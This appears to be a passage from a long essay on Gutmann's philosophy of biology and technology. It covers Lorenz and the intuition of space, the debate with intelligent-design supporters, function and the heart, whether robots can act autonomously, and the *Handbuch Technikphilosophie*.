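The organ of balance in the inner ear, for example, has three semicircular canals set roughly at right angles to one another. Uexküll tried to derive the three dimensions of space from their position, and Lorenz went further, saying that such organs in a sense are our intuition of space. Gutmann asks how Lorenz knows that this intuition fits reality. To judge the fit, Lorenz must already be able to distinguish three-dimensional conditions from others, and he cannot have got that ability from the theory he is defending.

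Gutmann prefers Janich's explanation that three-dimensionality comes from the rules by which people shape bodies. A worker can halve a block with a flat cut, halve it again at right angles to the first cut, and halve it a third time at right angles to both. But no rule limits the worker to three cuts. A fourth cut at right angles to the other three is impossible, which looks more like a fact about the world than a norm for shaping bodies.

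Lorenz's own text also contains the beginnings of a good answer to the dilemma. He notes that physicists work with more dimensions than anyone can picture. On his view, then, people can go beyond what they inherited. They can start with a rough, evolved grasp of space and time, build a science with it, and use that science to find out where the grasp fails. The first step is not absolutely secure, but it does not need to be if each step can be corrected later. An evolutionary epistemologist can add that explaining how people came to tell true from false is different from deciding which statements are true. For example, whether the branch is two metres away does not depend on the biological history of the monkey's judgement of distance.

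This answer succeeds against the strongest version of Gutmann's conclusion, that time cannot be derived from evolution. If "time" is only a summary of ways of speaking, it did not evolve as the inner ear did. But the ability to notice that one thing follows another may well have evolved, and Gutmann says little about it. His argument is stronger against anyone who uses evolution to justify the categories, because biologists cannot date or order anything in evolution without already accepting standards of time.

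### The exchange on intelligent design

Gutmann remarks in passing that a theory of evolution protected from refutation would be an easy target for a well-made case for intelligent design. Its supporters hold that natural causes cannot, even in principle, explain certain features of living things, and that an intelligent designer can. The year before, Gutmann and Willem Warnecke had debated intelligent design against Wolf-Ekkehard Lönnig and Frieder Meis in the journal *Religion, Staat, Gesellschaft* ("Religion, State, Society").

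Lönnig was a biologist who had published specialist work, according to the Berlin weekly Jungle World. He had criticised Darwinian theory and endorsed intelligent design on his page at a Max Planck Institute. The institute closed the page in 2003 after the biologists Ulrich Kutschera and Bert Hölldobler led protests.

The debate had three rounds. Lönnig and Meis almost certainly wrote the defence in each, since IxTheo lists both as subjects of two of Gutmann's publications, which fits the two replies he wrote with Warnecke. The first defence, "Intelligent Design (ID) liefert wissenschaftliche Erklärungen" ("Intelligent Design Provides Scientific Explanations"), probably answered an opening critique by Gutmann. He and Warnecke responded with "ID – oder wie die Sprache feiert" ("ID, or How Language Goes on Holiday"), an allusion to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that philosophical problems arise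 when language goes on holiday. The second defence was *Intelligent Design ist eine wissenschaftliche Theorie* ("Intelligent Design Is a Scientific Theory", 2006), to which Gutmann and Warnecke replied with "Schuster bleibe bei seinen Leisten" ("Cobbler, Stick to Your Last"). The third round ended with the four-page *Intelligent Design als integraler Bestandteil der modernen Biologie* (2006), which makes the larger claim that intelligent design is an integral part of modern biology.

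Gutmann's other work suggests what he and Warnecke meant by language on holiday. The word "design" has a clear use when somebody plans and makes something. A biologist who models a leg as a lever has no reason to infer that an engineer made the leg. The comparison with Watt also shows that an explanation by design would have to include what the designer started from, altered and was trying to improve. One can give these details for Watt, but supporters of intelligent design usually cannot give any of them for their designer.

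Supporters of intelligent design reply that biologists can recognise design just as an archaeologist can recognise a worked flint without knowing who made it or why. They often point to organs whose parts seem useless until all are in place, and which therefore, they say, could not have developed gradually. Gutmann cannot simply dismiss this argument, because the Frankfurt theory also requires every intermediate form to work. But a Frankfurt biologist who cannot find a workable series keeps looking for one, whereas a supporter of intelligent design treats the failure as evidence of a designer. The comparison with the flint is also weak, because archaeologists know a great deal about people and how they work stone.

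The argument from language is not enough by itself, because Gutmann allows "develop" to be extended from steam engines to chickens and so cannot reject "design" merely because the word comes from technology. The better objection is that the extended use of "develop" leads to series of forms that biologists can compare with fossils, while an unspecified designer is compatible with any fossil.

Gutmann opposed intelligent design but also disagreed with Kutschera, its best-known German critic. In the 2007 paper, he rejects the claim that biology has one theory of evolution and cites Kutschera's textbook as an example of that claim.

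## The Karlsruhe chair: life, technology and robots

Gutmann became professor of the philosophy of technology at Karlsruhe, but the year is unconfirmed. IxTheo lists his employer as the University of Karlsruhe, which became part of KIT in 2009, so he may have been appointed before the merger. This is weak evidence, because the publisher Springer was still using the old name in 2017. He was at KIT by November 2011, when a paper about service robots listed it as his address.

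In June 2026 KIT listed Gutmann as one of five professors of philosophy, alongside Gregor Betz, Rafaela Hillerbrand, Michael Schefczyk and Christian Seidel. A KIT page last changed in November 2021 also lists him on the seven-member board of directors of the Institute of Technology Futures, with two other philosophers, two researchers in science communication, a sociologist and a historian. Nothing suggests that either post had changed by December 2026.

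At Karlsruhe, Gutmann continued to ask what biologists borrow from engineers, although the chair's title makes the move look like a change of subject. He also began to ask what engineers borrow when they call a machine "intelligent", "evolved" or "autonomous".

### The technical form of knowledge

The largest work of these years is Gutmann (2017), *Leben und Form* ("Life and Form"), a 395-page book. Its thesis, summarized in the subtitle "On the technical form of knowledge of the living", is that biologists' knowledge of living things takes the form of knowledge about making and using things. The claim is about knowledge, so it does not imply that organisms are machines.

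The book's fifteen chapters fall into four parts. The first concerns what it is for something to be an object of knowledge, the second the theory of biology, the third theoretical biology, and the fourth reflection on the theories themselves. A theory of biology examines what biologists do, for instance how they justify treating a bat's wing and a human arm as corresponding parts. Theoretical biology is part of biology itself and offers general accounts of organisms and evolution. The theory of biology comes before theoretical biology, as one would expect from a pupil of Janich.

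Philosophie.ch lists two essays from the same period on the thesis's main terms, "Leben und Technik" ("Life and Technology", 2011) and "Über 'Funktion'" ("On 'Function'", 2015). The heart illustrates why function matters here. At rest, an adult's heart pushes out about 70 millilitres of blood per beat and beats about 70 times a minute, which makes 4.9 litres a minute, or almost 300 litres an hour. The whole body contains only about five litres and cannot make blood that fast, so the same blood must keep returning to the heart. The English physician William Harvey used an argument of this kind in 1628 to show that blood circulates. Arguing this way means treating the heart as a pump, with a volume per stroke, a rate and one-way valves, all of which people understand because they build and repair pumps.

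Gutmann had already stated in 2004 that pumping becomes the heart's function when somebody applies the model of a pump to it for a purpose. Many philosophers of biology instead hold that pumping is the function because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped. Their account explains how a heart can fail in an animal that nobody has ever examined. Gutmann can reply that before biologists can find out which effects selection favoured, they must mark off the heart from its surroundings and describe what it does, which already requires the model of a pump. The reply seems right about how biologists come to know a function. But it does not follow that the function itself depends on the model, just as the circulation of the blood did not depend on Harvey describing it.

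If the thesis is correct, biologists do not need a special substance or force that all living things share. "Life" in the scientific sense would sum up their descriptions of organisms, much as "time" sums up descriptions of processes in the 2007 paper. It would also differ from the life that a person leads and tries to make sense of. A physiologist, for example, can measure a patient's pulse without learning whether the patient's life is going well. "Life and human life", an essay listed in IxTheo, is about how the scientific concept relates to the "hermeneutic" concept of life as a person lives it. The title of another essay on dead bodies, "Tote Körper und tote Leiber" (2008), uses both German words for a body, *Körper* for the physical object and *Leib* for the body as somebody lives in it.

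Growth is a harder case for the thesis than the heartbeat. A heart forms from dividing cells and begins to beat long before it is finished, whereas nobody builds a pump by letting one small part multiply. Gutmann can say that biologists understand growth through several technical models together, such as moulding, folding and the control of chemical reactions. But then nothing people build corresponds to the whole process, and biologists have to study embryos to find out how the models fit together.

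### What a machine would need in order to act

At Karlsruhe, Gutmann worked with Michael Decker, a specialist in technology assessment who studies robots. In November 2011 they and five colleagues proposed a way to assess robots outside industrial production, in places such as farms, public transport and private homes. *Service robotics* (Decker, Dillmann and colleagues, 2011) argues that the technical, economic, legal, philosophical and psychological parts of an assessment should all start from the person who deals with the robot. Sometimes that person acts by means of the robot, but the person may also become "a pure object" of the system, as a hospital patient might.

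The following year the two edited *Robo- and Informationethics* (Decker and Gutmann 2012), a book from a KIT symposium on the limits of human self-substitution, meaning the replacement of human abilities by technical ones. In the introduction, they ask whether expressions such as "autonomous systems", "artificial moral agents" and "evolutionary robotics" properly characterise the devices or are only metaphors. They want an answer before the ethical debate starts, including the debate about robots in health care and warfare. The order matters because one can ask whether a robot is to blame for an injury only if it really acts. Otherwise, the blame must lie with the people who built it, bought it or sent it out.

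Decker and Gutmann raise the question without settling it, but their introduction's premises and Gutmann's earlier papers together provide an argument that starts from what defines human beings. They hold that it is how people handle tools within a shared form of life, not tool-making alone, although archaeologists use tools to tell early cultures apart. They quote the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who held that human beings are distinguished by their work, a "system of human activities" that includes language, art and science. Words such as "act" and "decide" have their ordinary use within this system. People who act have a purpose and choose a means to it, and others may ask them for their reasons and hold them responsible for the result.

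In this system, a robot is a means. Suppose one carries clean linen to a hospital ward by either of two corridors, 40 and 60 metres long, and its program adds 30 metres to the length of any corridor with an obstacle in it. When a trolley blocks the shorter corridor, that corridor counts as 70 metres, so the robot takes the longer one. A nurse may say that it decided to go round. This is accurate in one respect, because the robot selected a route and nobody steered it, which is roughly what engineers mean by "autonomous". But the hospital decided that the ward needed linen, and the hospital receives the complaint if the robot injures someone.

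"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". Shala (2014), in *Die Autonomie des Menschen und der Maschine*, a master's thesis that Gutmann and Armin Grunwald supervised, traces it from Greek cities that wanted independence from other powers to Kant's idea of a person who gives himself the moral law. By this standard, the linen robot would have to set its own purposes, be able to give them up, and answer for them to others. Until then, "it decided" means that the robot moved as a person who had decided would have moved. Gutmann restricted talk about animals in the same way in 2004, by adding "as if".

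Shala also considers a more generous reading, in which a machine's autonomy extends the autonomy of the people who hand tasks over to it. This describes the linen robot rather well, because the nurse can do more with it and remains the one who acts.

A speaker can test such expressions with an idea from inferentialism, the view that the meaning of a statement lies in what it follows from and what follows from it. Gutmann thinks this view shares important aspects with methodical constructivism. Someone who calls a colleague autonomous accepts that the colleague can make promises, refuse an order and deserve blame. Someone who calls a robot autonomous but accepts none of this about it is using the word as a comparison. The test requires no theory of what goes on inside the robot.

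Changes in the meaning of words pose a problem for the argument. "Calculate" once described something that only people did, and nobody now thinks a pocket calculator calculates metaphorically. Shala notes that people readily accept that machines weave and bake, and hesitate only over mental, social and moral words. If speakers gradually accept more of the usual inferences about robots, "autonomous" could likewise come to apply to them without the "as if". Gutmann can hardly object that the word comes from human life, since he accepts the extended use of "develop".

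The hospital sets many of the nurse's purposes as well as the robot's, so this alone does not distinguish them. The difference is that the nurse can refuse and explain why. If refusing and explaining are abilities, a machine might acquire them. If responsibility is instead a status that people grant one another, they might grant it to a machine, as the law already treats companies as persons in some respects. The argument therefore does not establish a permanent boundary between people and machines, but it does justify asking anyone who calls a machine autonomous what else they are prepared to accept about it.

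Other philosophers doubt that literal truth and metaphor are the only options. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that agency comes in degrees. In Longin's view, theories that require intentional mental states and theories that count almost anything as an agent both fail to distinguish between the capacities of different AI systems. A scale of agency would place the linen robot above a thermostat and far below the nurse, whereas calling the robot's agency metaphorical would not rank them.

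### Machines that evolve

Gutmann and Decker edited another volume with Julia Knifka, *Evolutionary Robotics, Organic Computing and Adaptive Ambience* (2015). It deals with the habit of describing bodies as machines and machines as living or acting things. ITAS's *New publication on robotics* (2016), a notice from KIT's institute for technology assessment, explains that contributors from engineering, technology assessment and philosophy examine what happens when scientists adopt such language uncritically. One danger is that the practical work of engineers is overlooked and everything comes to look like a machine.

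Gutmann himself describes a horse as a machine in his biological work, so the criticism could seem to apply to him. His defence would be that he states which model he is using and for what purpose, whereas a careless speaker forgets the model and concludes that the horse simply is a machine.

Weingarten and Gutmann argued in 1993 that Darwin modelled evolution on breeding. "Evolutionary robotics" now applies the metaphor of evolution to a procedure that is itself much like breeding. An engineer might generate a hundred control programs for a walking robot, keep the ten that carry it furthest, vary them and test the next hundred. Like a breeder, the engineer chooses an aim and a rule for selecting, whereas in nature nobody chooses the aim. An engineer who cites the procedure's success as evidence about natural evolution would first have to show that this difference does not matter.

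These writings date from an earlier stage of robotics. In *Service robots in the mirror of reflective research*, Decker (2012) described the service robots of the time as prototypes for specific settings outside factories. More recent systems challenge the argument more strongly. In April 2025, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore still denied, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, that AI systems had genuine agency or autonomy, partly because they worked within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That phrase describes the linen robot better than the AI agents of late 2026, which plan many intermediate steps that no programmer wrote down. The question of who is responsible for the result applies to both. No publication by Gutmann on these newer systems is confirmed.

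### The handbook

He has come closest as an editor. *Handbuch Technikphilosophie* (Gutmann, Wiegerling and Rathgeber, 2024) contains forty chapters on the philosophy of technology. Klaus Wiegerling works at KIT's institute for technology assessment, and Benjamin Rathgeber is a professor at the Munich School of Philosophy. After the introduction, seventeen chapters cover the history of the subject and its neighbouring fields, from antiquity to aesthetics. The other twenty-two cover current debates and applications, including implants, synthetic biology and simulation.

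Gutmann wrote the chapter on life and, with Knifka, the one on metaphors in descriptions of technology. Others wrote the chapters on artificial intelligence. Klaus Fischer wrote the general one, Klaus Mainzer the one on autonomous systems, and Christian Wadephul, Marie-Claire Haag and Magnus Kulke the one on machine learning. Bruno Gransche wrote about technical autonomy and Decker about robotics.

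In the introduction, Gutmann and Wiegerling explain why a handbook cannot simply list technologies. The list would be out of date by the time it appeared, and its compilers would still need to know what counts as technical. They could not decide this by what people call a technique or a technology. People speak of a discus thrower's technique, which may not belong in the book. Arguing may belong there, although nobody calls it a technology.

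Gutmann and Wiegerling date the philosophy of technology from Ernst Kapp's *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877). For about a century its main subjects were craft and industrial machinery, but over the past fifty years information technology has increasingly replaced them. They think this shift changed the idea of technology. A tool helps a person do something, but information technology also shapes how people access the world, and it can increasingly replace human intelligence as well as improve it.

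Gutmann and Wiegerling then distinguish several ways of doing the philosophy of technology. In the most familiar, the philosopher takes technology as a given object and asks about its principles and effects. A more ambitious version follows Kant, who thought that the questions of what one can know, should do and may hope all lead back to what a human being is. In this version, technology takes the place of the human being, and all knowledge is understood through what people can bring about. Its model is Plessner's philosophical anthropology, although Gutmann and Wiegerling leave open whether his project succeeded. The most radical version makes thinking itself the subject, as an activity that produces its objects along with its knowledge of them.

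For this last step they use Aristotle's distinction, which they trace to *Leben und Form*, between what comes first in time and what comes first in the order of the matter. A child learns to think about things, such as the words in a sentence, long before thinking about thought. But to understand what the child is doing, one first needs an account of thought. Gutmann's reconstruction of evolution, which starts from living animals, has the same structure.

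In 2012 Decker and Gutmann proposed that technology is the form of human action in general. Arguing, praying and discus throwing would then all be technical, and it would be hard to say what a philosopher of technology studies that other philosophers do not. Gutmann and Wiegerling admit that such general reflection on means may go beyond the limits of the discipline. Their more modest point is easier to accept. Philosophers who join engineering projects sometimes change the product, for example by supplying results from the logic of time for a system's design, so they have to examine their own part in making what they study.

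### Back to the beginning of a science

IxTheo lists another book, *Konstruktion und Wirklichkeit* ("Construction and Reality"), first among Gutmann's newest publications but gives no year, so its date is unconfirmed. The subtitle refers to "exemplary reconstructions" of the methodical beginning in the sciences, the central concern of Janich's school. IxTheo also names Janich, who died in 2016, as a related author, but this applies to Gutmann's work as a whole and does not show that Janich contributed to the book.

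Gutmann's abstract with the reversed title, *Wirklichkeit und Konstruktion*, treats the same theme. It describes how the school extended its method from mathematics and physics to the life sciences, psychology and history. The culturalists then tried to give a foundation to the basic structures of everyday knowledge as well, which the school had until then used only as a resource.

This last step is risky for a philosophy that began with everyday practice because such practice seemed to need no foundation. If grinding plates and breeding horses need a foundation, that foundation may need one too. Inferentialism may avoid this regress, because people who ask one another for reasons are already engaged in a practice. They can question any part of it while relying on the rest, so they don't have to justify all of it at once. But this starting point is much less orderly than the one Lorenzen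 had in mind.
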